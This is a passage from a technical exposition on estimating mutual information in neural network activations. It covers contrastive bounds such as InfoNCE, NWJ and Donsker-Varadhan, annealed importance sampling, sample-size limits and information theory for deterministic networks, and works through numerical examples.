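In practice, a researcher uses a batch of K matched pairs for K tasks. For each activation vector, its own input is the right answer and the other K − 1 inputs in the batch are the wrong ones. With K = 4, the scores form a 4 × 4 table in which each row is one task and the matched scores lie on the diagonal.

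| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Probability of the match | log(4 × probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.810 | 1.175 |
| t₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.610 | 0.893 |
| t₃ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.399 | 0.469 |
| t₄ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.810 | 1.175 |

In the first row the exponentials are 20.1, 1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 24.8, so the match has a probability of 20.1/24.8 = 0.810. The InfoNCE estimate for this batch is the average of the last column, 0.93 nats. The third row contributes least because the critic cannot separate x₃ from x₄.

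The other formulas give quite different values for the same table. The matched scores average 2.5, and e^{f} averages 2.105 over the twelve mismatched entries. The Donsker-Varadhan estimate is 2.5 − log 2.105 = 1.76 nats, and the NWJ estimate is 2.5 − 2.105/e = 1.73 nats. Both exceed log 4 = 1.39 nats, the upper limit for an InfoNCE estimate with four pairs.

Adding 5 to every score in the first row would leave the InfoNCE estimate at 0.93 nats, because the probabilities in that row would not change, but it would lower the Donsker-Varadhan estimate from 1.76 to −0.35 nats. The scores of a critic trained with InfoNCE may include any such offsets, so they are not estimates of the density ratio, and using them in another bound can give a useless result.

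### Why InfoNCE is a lower bound and cannot exceed log K

Van den Oord and colleagues originally derived the InfoNCE bound using an approximation. Poole and colleagues were the first to prove that InfoNCE is a lower bound for every K, and their proof is only a few lines long.

Let x₁ be the input that produced t and let x₂ to x_K be independent inputs. The extra inputs say nothing about t, so the information between t and the whole list equals I(X;T). Now write m for the average of e^{f(xⱼ,t)} over the list, and apply the NWJ bound to the whole list with the critic

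1 + log [ e^{f(x₁,t)} / m ].

The result is

I(X;T) ≥ 1 + E[log e^{f(x₁,t)}/m] − E₀[e^{f(x₁,t)}/m].

In the last term, t is independent of all K inputs, so x₁ is no different from the others. The average stays the same if any other xⱼ takes its place in the numerator. Averaging over all K choices turns the numerator into m, and m/m = 1. The last term therefore cancels the 1 at the front, leaving

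I(X;T) ≥ E[log e^{f(x₁,t)}/m],

which is log K − L_K.

The average m is over K exponentials, including the matched pair's e^{f(x₁,t)}. None of them is negative, so m is at least e^{f(x₁,t)}/K. The fraction e^{f(x₁,t)}/m therefore can't exceed K, and its logarithm can't exceed the ceiling of log K. This holds for every batch, whatever the critic or data.

In the 10-nat Gaussian example, InfoNCE with K = 64 gives at most 4.16 nats. It could return 10 nats only if each batch contained more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, pairs. Averaging over many small batches reduces the scatter but doesn't raise the limit. With K = 64, the estimates for two layers that carry 10 and 20 nats could both be close to 4.16 nats.

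Poole and colleagues point out that, because the best critic does not depend on K, a researcher can train with small batches and evaluate with large ones. A batch of 22,000 requires 484 million scores. This is practical if the critic is the dot product of one vector computed from x and another computed from t, because the network that computes each vector then runs only 22,000 times. A critic that takes x and t together has to run once for every pair, but it can represent kinds of dependence that a dot product of vectors of modest length cannot.

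Small batches can also weaken the training signal. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* that this signal fades as InfoNCE approaches log K. The gradient depends on how much probability the critic gives to the wrong inputs, so it is close to zero once the match has nearly all the probability, and rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic can then swamp it. The critic may need only colour to tell a photograph of a dog from 63 random photographs, so training does little to teach it the finer details that would matter among 22,000.

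As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose FlatNCE, which leaves the matched pair out of the denominator. Its gradients concentrate on the highest-scoring wrong inputs and do not vanish at log K. But the objective always equals 1 by construction, so although it can train a critic, mutual information has to be estimated with another formula.

The proof also requires the mismatched inputs to be drawn independently from the same distribution as the matched input. In speech experiments, van den Oord and colleagues tried drawing mismatched inputs only from the same speaker. This can be a sensible way to train features, but in a measurement the speaker's identity would no longer help to find the match, so the bound would apply to the information that remains once the speaker is known.

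### The divergence that InfoNCE reaches

Even when the log K ceiling is well above the true mutual information, InfoNCE with the best possible critic is still too low. For this reason, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues argue in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (ICLR 2026) that InfoNCE, which is a tight bound on a different quantity, is not a valid estimator of mutual information.

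That quantity is a form of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For a given t, the list has K possible distributions, one for each position of the match. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence from each distribution to their mixture, and it equals the information that the list and t together give about the position. InfoNCE with the best critic equals this divergence.

The mutual information is also an average KL divergence from the same K distributions, but to a list in which all the inputs are independent of t. The mixture is the reference that makes the average smallest, so

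best InfoNCE = I(X;T) − average KL(mixture ‖ independent list).

The last term is the information gained by learning that the list contains a match. InfoNCE omits this term because its classifier is always given a list that contains the matching input. For dependent variables, the term is positive at every finite K, so InfoNCE always stays below the true mutual information.

To see how large the gap is, suppose the input takes one of M equally likely values and the activation is an exact copy of it, so that the mutual information is log M. The best classifier makes mistakes only when some of the K − 1 wrong inputs equal the right one. If B of them do, it can only divide its probability equally among the B + 1 copies, so InfoNCE is log K minus the average of log(1 + B).

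Ryu and colleagues also give a ceiling that is meant to be sharper than log K:

I(X;T) − log(1 + (e^{I(X;T)} − 1)/K).

The table compares it with the exact values for the copied input, which are 1.39 and 6.93 nats (2 and 10 bits).

| True mutual information | K | log K | Best InfoNCE | Sharper ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 64 | 4.16 | 1.36 | 1.34 |
| 6.93 | 1,024 | 6.93 | 6.36 | 6.24 |

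The formula gives roughly the right size for the gap, but it is not a ceiling, since the best InfoNCE value is above it in every row. The derivation uses Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction: it needs the average of a logarithm to be at least the logarithm of the average. The correct direction gives a floor. With the best critic, InfoNCE is at least

I(X;T) − log(1 + (R − 1)/K),

where R is the average density ratio over matched pairs. For the copied input R equals M, and the floor coincides with the last column of the table. The conclusion that InfoNCE is always too low does not depend on the faulty step.

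In the 10-nat Gaussian example, R is e²⁰, so the floor's formula guarantees an error below log 2, or 0.69 nats, only once K reaches about 485 million. The actual error may well fall below log 2 at a smaller K.

### InfoNCE-anchor

Ryu and colleagues repair InfoNCE by adding one more answer to the multiple-choice task, "none of these", which they call the anchor. Some of the lists now contain no match, and the classifier has to recognise them. If the proportion of such lists is ν/(K + ν), the correct probabilities are

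P(i) = rᵢ / (ν + r₁ + … + r_K) and P(none) = ν / (ν + r₁ + … + r_K).

As before, e^{f(xᵢ,t)} replaces each rᵢ and the critic is trained on the cross-entropy loss, but here the anchor's weight, ν, is fixed. In the first row of the batch above, with ν = 1, the probability of "none" is 1/25.8, or about 4%. Adding 5 to all four scores would leave the ordinary InfoNCE probabilities unchanged, but it would cut the probability of "none" to 0.03%, which would raise the loss on lists without a match. The best critic is therefore the logarithm of the density ratio, with no arbitrary offset.

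With K = 1 and ν = 1, the task is to decide whether a single pair is matched or mismatched, which is ordinary logistic regression. The odds of a match then equal the density ratio. Ryu and colleagues found that larger K gave more accurate estimates on images and text.

Once the critic is trained, the estimate is its average score over matched pairs:

Î = E[f(x,t)].

This plug-in estimate puts the learned ratio into the definition of mutual information as if it were the true one. It has no ceiling at log K, because nothing limits the scores, but it is not a bound. Song and Ermon proved that the average logarithm of a candidate ratio cannot exceed the mutual information if the ratio averages exactly 1 over independent pairs. A trained critic may not meet this condition. The estimate is 0.69 nats too high if every learned ratio is double the true one, and 0.69 nats too low if every learned ratio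 is half the true one.

A researcher who wants a guarantee can add 1 to the scores of the same critic and put them into the NWJ bound. On fresh pairs this gives

E[f(x,t)] + 1 − E₀[e^{f(x,t)}],

which is a valid lower bound in expectation but brings back the exponential variance. The anchor avoids that variance in the final estimate by leaving the normalization unchecked.

Ryu and colleagues also trained image features with the anchor, which did not improve them. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a linear classifier was 66.0% accurate with features from ordinary InfoNCE and 65.7% accurate with features from the anchored version. A training objective can work well without measuring mutual information accurately, so InfoNCE's success in training networks is little evidence for using it to measure mutual information in them.

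### Compromises between bias and variance

InfoNCE gives stable estimates, but they are too low when the mutual information is large. The Donsker-Varadhan and NWJ estimates can reach large values but have high variance. Two other methods let the researcher choose a compromise between this bias and variance.

Poole and colleagues start from the bound that proved InfoNCE and change the denominator. Instead of the batch average m, they use a mixture

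D = α m + (1 − α) a(t),

where α lies between 0 and 1 and a(t) is a trained positive function. The interpolated bound is

I(X;T) ≥ 1 + E[log e^{f(x₁,t)}/D] − E₀[e^{f(x₁,t)}/D].

The interpolated bound is InfoNCE at α = 1 and the NWJ bound with a trained a(t) at α = 0. For any α below 1, the last term no longer reduces to a constant, so the researcher needs activation vectors that are independent of every input in the list. Poole and colleagues obtain them by holding one pair out of each batch.

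Since D is at least α/K times the matched exponential, the logarithm in the middle term can't exceed log(K/α), which Poole and colleagues give as the bound's maximum. But the formula allows up to 1 nat more, because the last term can be close to zero for α below 1. With K = 64 and α = 0.01, log(K/α) is 8.8 nats. Raising it to 10 nats requires α = 0.003, which brings the bound closer to NWJ, with its larger variance. Every α gives a valid lower bound, though a poor choice makes it less accurate.

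SMILE, from Song and Ermon, keeps the Donsker-Varadhan formula but limits the exponentials in the normalizing term:

Î = E[f(x,t)] − log E₀[clip(e^{f(x,t)}, e^{−τ}, e^{τ})].

The clip function replaces any value above e^{τ} with e^{τ} and any value below e^{−τ} with e^{−τ}. This reduces the variance because rare pairs with very large scores can no longer dominate the average. A very large τ recovers the Donsker-Varadhan estimate. When τ = 0, the normalizing term is zero and only the average score over matched pairs remains.

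SMILE is not a lower bound even with unlimited data. Capping the largest exponentials shrinks the normalizing term, which raises the estimate. In the batch of four, τ = 1 affects only one mismatched score, the 2 in the third row, and raises the estimate from 1.76 to 1.96 nats. In the 10-nat Gaussian example, a perfect critic with τ = 5 would give about 11.9 nats regardless of the number of pairs. A larger τ would reduce this bias but increase the scatter. No value of τ is right for every layer, because the best choice depends on the mutual information the researcher is trying to find.

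### Joining a decoder to a critic

Most inputs in an InfoNCE list are easy to rule out, because they are drawn at random and have nothing in common with the matching input. A decoder could supply mismatched inputs that are harder to rule out. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to combine contrastive and generative bounds.

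Their generalized multi-sample bound, GIWAE, draws the K − 1 wrong inputs from a decoder q(x|t) instead of from the distribution of the data. The bound has two parts:

I(X;T) ≥ E[log q(x|t)/p(x)] + E[log e^{f(x₁,t)}/m].

The first part is the Barber-Agakov bound for the decoder. The second is a contrastive term, in which the critic distinguishes the true input from the decoder's samples. If the critic gives every input the same score, the second part is zero and only the Barber-Agakov bound remains. If the decoder ignores t and samples from p(x), the first part is zero and the second is InfoNCE.

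The best critic is now the logarithm of p(x|t)/q(x|t), plus any function of t, so it only has to learn to correct the decoder's errors. The contrastive term still can't exceed log K, but it is added to the decoder's bound. In the Gaussian example, the decoder that assumes unit variance gives 6.3 nats on its own. With K = 64, the combined bound can reach at most 10.5 nats, just above the true value, while InfoNCE alone can reach at most 4.16 nats.

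This requires extra knowledge and computation. The first part contains p(x), so the researcher has to know the probability of each input, as in an experiment with generated inputs. Each activation vector also needs its own list of imitations, so the inputs in a batch cannot be reused across tasks. For the 32 random tokens with a decoder loss of 16 nats, the decoder alone gives 330 nats, and a contrastive term with K = 64 could add at most 4.

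Brekelmans and colleagues tested these ideas on generative models for which they knew all the relevant densities. One was a variational autoencoder that turns 100 random numbers into an image of a handwritten digit. The true mutual information between the numbers and the image was about 80.8 nats. A trained Gaussian decoder, predicting the numbers from the image, gave 44.5 nats. Adding a contrastive term with the best possible critic raised this to 51.4 nats with K = 1,000 and 58.4 nats with K = 1,000,000. These gains are almost exactly log 1,000 and log 1,000,000, so the contrastive term was at its maximum both times. Without the decoder, the contrastive term gave only 13.8 nats with K = 1,000,000.

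### What annealing adds when the densities are known

Increasing K is an inefficient way to close such a gap, since each extra nat requires e times as many samples. Annealed importance sampling is much more efficient if the researcher knows both p(x) and p(t|x). In a network, this requires inputs with known probabilities and a layer with noise of a known form.

The only unknown is then the marginal density p(t), the average of p(t|x) over all inputs. Sampling random inputs is a poor way to compute it, because almost none of them could have produced t. Annealing moves from random inputs to suitable ones in small steps, through the intermediate distributions

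π_β(x|t) ∝ p(x) p(t|x)^β.

At β = 0 this is the data distribution p(x), and at β = 1 it is the true distribution of inputs given t. The algorithm draws an input from p(x), raises β slightly, changes the input at random in a way that preserves the new distribution, and repeats until β reaches 1. At each step it records the factor by which raising β changes the current input's weight, and the product of these factors is an estimate of p(t).

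The logarithm of this estimate is too low on average, which makes the estimate of mutual information an upper bound. Running the steps backwards, starting with the input that really produced t, gives a lower bound. Brekelmans and colleagues proved that with n equally spaced steps, and perfect mixing at each one, the gap between the two bounds is

(1/n) × [KL(p(x|t) ‖ p(x)) + KL(p(x) ‖ p(x|t))].

In the Gaussian example, the two divergences average 10 and 24.4 nats over t. A hundred steps would bring the bounds within 0.34 nats of each other, and a thousand within 0.03. InfoNCE could not return 10 nats with a batch smaller than 22,000.

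The bounds can be very tight even though real chains do not mix perfectly. With 30,000 steps, they placed the mutual information for the model of handwritten digits between 80.78 and 80.84 nats. With 100,000 steps, they placed it between 480 and 488 nats for a larger image generator.

If the researcher knows p(x) but not p(t|x), annealing can still help evaluate a trained critic. The method, MINE-AIS, uses the unnormalized decoder again and computes log Z(t), the term that the other contrastive bounds avoid, by annealing. Its backward chains should start with samples from the critic's distribution, but these are not available, so Brekelmans and colleagues start them with true inputs. As a result, the estimate is only approximately a lower bound unless the critic is perfect.

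These methods do not work for natural images or text. Brekelmans and colleagues state that their methods cannot directly estimate the information between real data and a network's encoding of it, because neither marginal density is available. Even with generated inputs, annealing towards a layer's activations would require running the network on an altered input at every step. For a large language model, 30,000 steps for each of thousands of activation vectors would mean tens of millions of runs.

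## Theorems on how much information a finite sample can show

When the densities are unknown, a researcher has only a finite number of recorded pairs, and two theorems establish limits on what such a sample can show. Song and Ermon proved that NWJ estimates have very high variance when the mutual information is large, even with the best possible critic. McAllester and Stratos proved that no method valid for every distribution can guarantee a large lower bound on mutual information without a very large sample.

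### The variance of NWJ with a perfect critic

Write r for the density ratio of a pair. NWJ's best critic is 1 + log r, and with it the estimate is

Î = (average of log r over matched pairs) + 1 − (average of r over n mismatched pairs).

The last average has a true value of exactly 1. If the n mismatched pairs are independent, its variance is Var(r)/n, where

Var(r) = E₀[r²] − 1 = E[r] − 1.

The second step holds because weighting mismatched pairs by r turns their distribution into that of matched pairs. By Jensen's inequality, E[r] is at least e^{E[log r]}, which is e^I. The matched pairs can only add to the variance, so

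Var(Î) ≥ (e^I − 1)/n.

In the 10-nat Gaussian example with n = 64, the variance is at least 22,025/64 = 344, so the standard deviation is at least 18 nats. Song and Ermon proved the same result for the Donsker-Varadhan bound in the limit of large n.

The true figure for this example is far higher, because Jensen's inequality is loose here. For one pair of coordinates, the log ratio of a matched pair is

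log r = −½ log(1 − ρ²) + (ρ/2)(u² − v²),

where u and v, the rescaled sum and difference of the two coordinates, are independent standard Gaussians. The average of e^{ρu²/2} is 1/√(1 − ρ), and the average of e^{−ρv²/2} is 1/√(1 + ρ). Multiplying the three factors gives E[r] = 1/(1 − ρ²). For 20 independent coordinates this becomes (1 − ρ²)^{−20}, which equals e^{2I}. The exact variance of the normalizing term is therefore

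(e^{2I} − 1)/n.

With 10 nats of mutual information and n = 64, the standard deviation is about 2,750 nats. A batch of 64 matched pairs yields 4,032 mismatched ones, and scoring all of them would reduce the standard deviation to about 350 nats.

### Why most batches read slightly too high

This experiment would rarely produce an error of thousands of nats. Nearly all mismatched pairs have ratios close to zero, and the average depends on rare pairs with log ratios around 10 nats. Only about 4% of batches of 64 mismatched pairs contain a ratio above 64, the value at which a single pair brings the average up to 1.

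The table shows what the two bounds give for different averages, if the matched pairs contribute exactly 10 nats.

| Largest ratio in the batch | Average ratio | NWJ estimate | Donsker-Varadhan estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 0.01 | 10.99 | 14.6 |
| 64 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| e⁸ | 47 | −36 | 6.2 |
| e¹² | 2,543 | −2,532 | 2.2 |

Most batches resemble the first row, so NWJ usually gives almost 11 nats. Rare, enormous underestimates balance these small overestimates, so the estimate can be correct on average even though it is too high for nearly every batch.

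Measuring the scatter between batches would not reveal the problem, because the measured variance will be far too small. About 90% of the true variance comes from pairs with log ratios above 30 nats. Since the average ratio is 1, fewer than one mismatched pair in 10¹³ can have a ratio that large.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) criticises the use of measured variance for this reason. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from weighted samples of another. NWJ's normalizing term is the simplest case, where the quantity averaged is the constant 1. The paper proves that importance sampling needs roughly e^I samples, up to a factor that depends on the scatter of log r. With far fewer samples, the estimated average usually falls short of 1. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) uses the same threshold for simulating rare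 events.

In the Gaussian example, e^I corresponds to about 22,000 mismatched pairs, but the log-ratio scatter of 3.6 nats could make the required number tens of times larger. Reducing the theoretical standard deviation to 1 nat would take 485 million pairs, most of them needed only to cover outcomes that almost never occur. The required number grows exponentially with the mutual information by either standard.

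### A limit on every guaranteed lower bound

McAllester and Stratos asked what any method could achieve, including methods nobody has invented. Suppose a method takes N pairs and returns a number B. Suppose also that, for every possible distribution, B is no higher than the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. They proved that for any distribution and any N of at least 50, with probability at least 0.96,

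B ≤ 2 log N + 5.

A million pairs allow a guarantee of about 33 nats, and a billion allow about 46. A guarantee of 100 nats requires about 4 × 10²⁰ pairs (log N = 47.5).

The proof constructs a second distribution that has little information but produces samples that look the same. For a discrete input, I(X;T) cannot exceed H(X), so a guaranteed lower bound on the mutual information is also a lower bound on the entropy. The continuous case follows because fine enough binning brings the mutual information between the binned variables as close as desired to the true value.

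We build the look-alike by sorting the possible inputs from most to least probable and choosing a whole number k. The first kN² inputs keep their probabilities, the next kN² share the remaining probability equally, and every other input gets zero. At most 2kN² inputs have nonzero probability, so the look-alike's entropy is at most log(2kN²).

Strings of 32 random tokens have an entropy of 346 nats. With N = 1,000 and k = 34, the look-alike distribution uses only 68 million strings, so its entropy is at most 18 nats. A sample of 1,000 strings from it has only about a 1.5% chance of containing any repeats, and a sample from the original distribution would almost never contain one. If neither sample has repeats, both have the same pattern of counts, with each string appearing once.

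The guarantee covers every distribution, so on the look-alike B must stay below log(2kN²) with probability at least 0.99. Repeats among the less common inputs could reveal the difference between the two distributions, but each distribution produces them with probability at most 0.505/k. Subtracting both of these probabilities from 0.99 shows that B stays below log(2kN²) on the original distribution with probability at least 0.99 − 1.01/k. Setting k = 34 gives a probability of 0.96 and a limit of 2 log N + 4.2, which McAllester and Stratos round up to 2 log N + 5.

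This argument covers only methods that use the counts of repeated values, so it doesn't cover a trained critic, which also uses the inputs. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) makes this restriction explicit and extends the theorem to other measures of dependence. A simpler look-alike removes the restriction. It chooses uniformly from a list of N² pairs drawn from the true distribution. Its mutual information is at most log N², or 2 log N, so B can exceed 2 log N on its samples at most 1% of the time.

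We then average over all the lists that could have been drawn. A sample of N pairs from a list contains N different entries with probability at least one half, and in that case it has the same distribution as N fresh pairs from the true distribution. On the true distribution, B can therefore exceed 2 log N at most 2% of the time. This holds whatever function of the data B is. For continuous variables, adding a little independent noise to each listed input and activation vector gives the look-alike a density without raising its mutual information above 2 log N.

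A related theorem gives a limit of log N when the distribution p of matched pairs is known exactly but only N samples are available from the distribution q of mismatched pairs. A fraction 1/N of q could consist of p. The KL divergence from p to q would then be at most log N, and N samples from q would miss that part at least a quarter of the time. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states a version with N samples from each distribution and concludes that guaranteed bounds need a sample size exponential in the mutual information I. The limit in the general theorem is 2 log N because N matched pairs can be recombined into about N² mismatched ones. The required number of pairs is then closer to e^{I/2} than to e^I, but still exponential in I.

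### The error in MINE's convergence proof

These results contradict the theorem, published with MINE, that the number of samples MINE needs grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos found that the proof misapplies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error in the average of a bounded quantity. The number of samples this inequality requires grows with the square of the quantity's range.

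The MINE proof assumes that the critic's scores f lie between −M and M. It then uses M as the range of e^f as well, although e^f can be as large as e^M. Correcting the mistake replaces a factor of M² with at least e^{2M}, which for M = 10 is an increase from 100 to at least 485 million. A separate proof that MINE converges with unlimited data doesn't depend on this step.

### Guarantees and accuracy

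The logarithmic limit applies to guarantees that hold for every distribution, so an estimate can still be accurate on a particular one. A program that always prints "10 nats" is accurate on the Gaussian example but has no guarantee of accuracy for other distributions.

NWJ can also give values above the limit. If a layer carried 100 nats and the critic were perfect, an estimate from 10,000 pairs would nearly always be about 101 nats, while the theorem allows a guarantee of at most 23. This is consistent with the theorem because NWJ is a lower bound only on average over many samples, and almost every estimate here would be above the true value.

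A larger critic doesn't raise the limit, because the theorem already covers every function of the data. Training the critic on separate data doesn't raise it either if the guarantee has to hold for any distribution that the evaluation pairs might come from. Song and Ermon point out that using a ratio other than the true one may lower the variance, but the bound is then looser.

Averaging over batches does not help either, because N counts the pairs in all the batches. Averaging 1,000 NWJ estimates from batches of 64 reduces the variance exactly as much as using one batch of 64,000. For the Donsker-Varadhan bound, averaging is worse than using one large batch, because each small batch's estimate is biased upward and averaging does not remove that bias. Averaging also does not raise the InfoNCE ceiling of log K.

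### What a researcher would have to know

The look-alike distributions show which kinds of knowledge could help. To escape the limit, a researcher needs a justified reason to rule them out.

A bound can exceed the sample-size limit if the researcher knows the input distribution. With random token strings, the decoder bound certified 324 nats from 10,000 test strings, although the limit for that sample size is 23. The researcher generated the test strings from a set much larger than N², and so can rule out a uniform distribution over a list of N² strings.

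Knowing the noise in a layer is not enough by itself. If the inputs came from a list of N² items and passed through the same noisy layer, the information would still be at most 2 log N. Known noise does allow a valid upper bound, which the theorem does not restrict. It also removes the exponential variance if the researcher treats a fixed set of N inputs as the whole population, because the marginal density of the activations is then the average of N known densities and only the sampling of the noise is uncertain. *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree* (2026) uses this approach for the encoder of an image model.

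In that setting, the log ratio of each noisy activation is at most log N, and raising all values below −c to −c increases the average by at most e^{−c}. A standard confidence interval for bounded quantities therefore applies. With 10,000 inputs, 100,000 noisy activations, c = 10 and a log-ratio standard deviation of 3.6 nats, the margin at 99% confidence is about 0.04 nats. But the information in this setting can't exceed log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, even if the layer carries more about inputs in general.

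Knowing the density ratio itself would help much more. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues, 2026) studies how precisely N samples can determine the average of a known log ratio when the distribution of the samples is unknown. One of its theorems gives a minimum width for the confidence interval, and this minimum shrinks as 1/N. In the Gaussian example, the minimum is only 0.003 nats for 10,000 pairs.

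They also state a much larger minimum, the sum of two KL divergences minus 2 log N. For a distribution with 100 nats, this would leave an uncertainty of at least 72 nats after a million samples. A coin is a counterexample to this minimum. Suppose one distribution gives heads a probability of 1 − e^{−100} and the other gives tails that probability, so the log ratio is about 100 for heads and −100 for tails. A million heads in a row would show, at 99% confidence, that the average log ratio is within about 0.001 nats of 100.

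### Parametric and smooth models

A parametric model removes the exponential cost completely if it is correct. Suppose a researcher knows that the data are Gaussian and correlated coordinate by coordinate, as in the running example. The standard error of a correlation measured from N pairs is about (1 − ρ²)/√N. Mutual information changes by ρ/(1 − ρ²) per unit of correlation, so the two factors of 1 − ρ² cancel, and the standard error of the total over 20 coordinates is

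ρ √(20/N).

With 10,000 pairs, this error is 0.036 nats when the mutual information is 10 nats and only 0.045 nats when it is 100. Foresti and colleagues point out a separate numerical problem. The formula magnifies rounding errors when ρ is close to 1, so a correlation stored with an error of one in a million limits the estimate to about 6.6 nats per coordinate.

This approach is weak because the data can't confirm the model. The same 10,000 pairs could have come from a list of 100 million, which would hold at most 18.4 nats of information, and the Gaussian formula would still return 100. A researcher who accepts the higher figure is relying on the model, which is reasonable for simulated data but hard to justify for a network's activations.

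Smoothness is a weaker assumption. Li (2026), in *Mutual Information Estimation via Triangular Transport Maps*, proved an error bound for a method that fits two densities to N training pairs, one conditional and one marginal, and averages the logarithm of their ratio over M fresh pairs. It uses invertible functions that transform the data into a simple distribution one coordinate at a time. The averaging error shrinks as 1/√M. The KL error of the conditional density shrinks as

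N^{−2α/(2α+d)},

where d is the total number of coordinates in both variables and α is, roughly, the number of derivatives the density has. When a parametric model contains the true distribution, Li cites faster asymptotic rates, with a bias that shrinks as 1/N.

Li's theorem requires a bounded region, a conditional density that stays between two positive limits, and α greater than d/2. For an input and a layer with 1,000 coordinates in total, it would require more than 500 derivatives. The Gaussian example doesn't qualify without a transformation, because Gaussian densities extend over an unbounded region and approach zero.

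The constants in Li's error bound also depend on b, the upper limit on the density. On a cube with sides of length 1, a conditional density that never exceeds b allows at most log b nats of mutual information, so allowing for 100 nats requires b to be at least e¹⁰⁰. The bound could therefore still require a number of samples exponential in the mutual information, even though its rate in N looks moderate.

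### Low dimension and limited alphabets

Low-dimensional structure makes learning easier, and Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the number of samples needed then depends on the dimension of the shared structure instead of the number of recorded coordinates. But the logarithmic limit applies even when X and T are single numbers. Foresti and colleagues give an example in which X is uniform between 0 and 1 and the second variable records which of m equal intervals contains it. The mutual information is log m, and a sample needs at least m pairs to include every interval. Estimating the mutual information from fewer pairs requires assumptions about the intervals missing from the sample.

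Foresti and colleagues also analysed the score-based diffusion estimator MINDE. If the scores change at a limited rate, the number of samples MINDE needs grows linearly with the number of coordinates in X and less than linearly with the mutual information. The rate depends strongly on the information per coordinate. For a pair of Gaussian coordinates with mutual information I, the maximum rate is about e^{2I} when little noise has been added. This is 2.7 in the running example, where each coordinate carries half a nat, but 22,000 if each carries 5 nats. Mutual information could therefore be far easier to estimate for a layer that spreads it over many coordinates than for one that concentrates the same amount in a few.

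If a discrete variable is known to have only S possible values, estimating its entropy takes a number of samples proportional to S/log S, according to earlier work cited by McAllester and Stratos. This is fewer than it takes to see every value. Since the entropy is at most log S, the number of samples is still nearly exponential in the largest information the variables could share. Even detecting a weak dependence takes many samples. *Entropy Equivalence Testing* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel on distinguishing zero mutual information from mutual information of at least ε. If both variables have S possible values and ε is below 1, this takes on the order of S/ε pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 50,000 possible tokens, activations divided into 50,000 cells, and ε = 0.1, that is about half a million pairs.

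### Measuring a bounded quantity instead

Another way around the limit is to measure something other than mutual information. Robertson and Koyejo applied the look-alike argument to total variation, which measures how well the best possible test can tell matched pairs from mismatched ones. Total variation is 0 for independent variables and never exceeds 1. With 2kN² possible values, the look-alike distribution can reach a total variation of 1 − 1/(2kN²), so the theorem allows guarantees over almost the entire scale.

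A critic that classifies pairs as matched or mismatched gives a lower bound on total variation, equal to the fraction of matched pairs it classifies correctly plus the fraction of mismatched pairs it classifies correctly, minus 1. Both fractions are averages with small sampling errors. But total variation quickly approaches its maximum of 1. It is already about 0.99 in the 10-nat Gaussian example, so a layer with 20 nats could score at most about 0.01 higher.

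## Theorems on networks without noise, and measurement with noise added

For most trained networks, a theorem gives the true value of I(X;T). In a deterministic network, it is typically infinite for a continuous input and exactly H(X) for a discrete one, regardless of what the network has learned. Researchers therefore measure a related quantity that is finite and changes with the weights, such as the information about the input that remains after they add noise to the activations.

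### Continuous inputs and infinite information

Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1 and a single unit copies it exactly. The activation rounded down to one decimal place carries log 10, or about 2.3, nats of information about X. Each further decimal place adds another 2.3 nats, so the total grows without limit.

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that the mutual information between a deterministic feed-forward network's inputs and activations is infinite for almost every choice of weights, under two conditions. At least part of the input distribution must have a continuous density on a closed and bounded region. The activation function must either have a continuous, strictly positive slope, like tanh and the sigmoid, or change distances only by factors between two positive limits,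 like leaky ReLU. The exceptions, such as setting all the weights to zero, have zero volume in the space of weights.

The proof depends on how fast entropy grows as the rounding becomes finer. If T varies continuously in d dimensions, rounding each coordinate to cells of width 1/m gives an entropy of roughly d log m. A narrow layer can reduce d to its own width but not to zero. With a 100-dimensional input followed by layers of 10 units and 1 unit, the last layer still has d = 1, so its entropy grows without limit. Since the input determines the activations, H(T|X) is zero at every level of rounding, and all of this entropy is information about X. The mutual information is therefore infinite for every layer, which makes the difference between two layers meaningless.

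### Discrete inputs and constant information

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that, for discrete inputs and strictly increasing activation functions, the information equals H(X) for all weights outside a set of zero volume. Two different inputs x and x′ produce the same first-layer activations only if every unit's weight vector is perpendicular to x − x′. Randomly chosen weights meet that condition with probability zero, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. Different inputs therefore produce different activations, so H(X|T) is zero.

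Many experiments treat the N distinct inputs in a data set as the whole population. I(X;T) is then log N at every layer, before, during and after training. For 4,096 inputs it is 8.3 nats, even in a layer with one unit, because small differences in a single real number are enough to identify the input. Language models also have discrete inputs, and there is evidence that they map different prompts to different activations, although their layers do not meet the conditions of these theorems.

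### ReLU units and finite precision

A ReLU unit outputs zero for every negative input, so its slope is not always positive and Amjad and Geiger's theorem does not cover it. The information is still often infinite. For example, if X is uniform between −1 and 1 and T is the larger of X and 0, T is zero for half of the inputs but varies continuously over the other half, so the information is infinite. The information is finite if the activations take only discrete values, which can happen if the inputs lie in separate clusters and every unit's output is constant across each cluster. Amjad and Geiger point out that the weights producing such cases occupy a positive volume, so these cases are not negligible.

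With discrete inputs, ReLU units can bring the information below H(X) by merging some inputs. The information changes only when two inputs merge or separate. In a wide layer, two inputs merge only if every unit gives them the same activation. Step functions impose a stricter limit, because d units that are each on or off can carry at most d log 2 nats.

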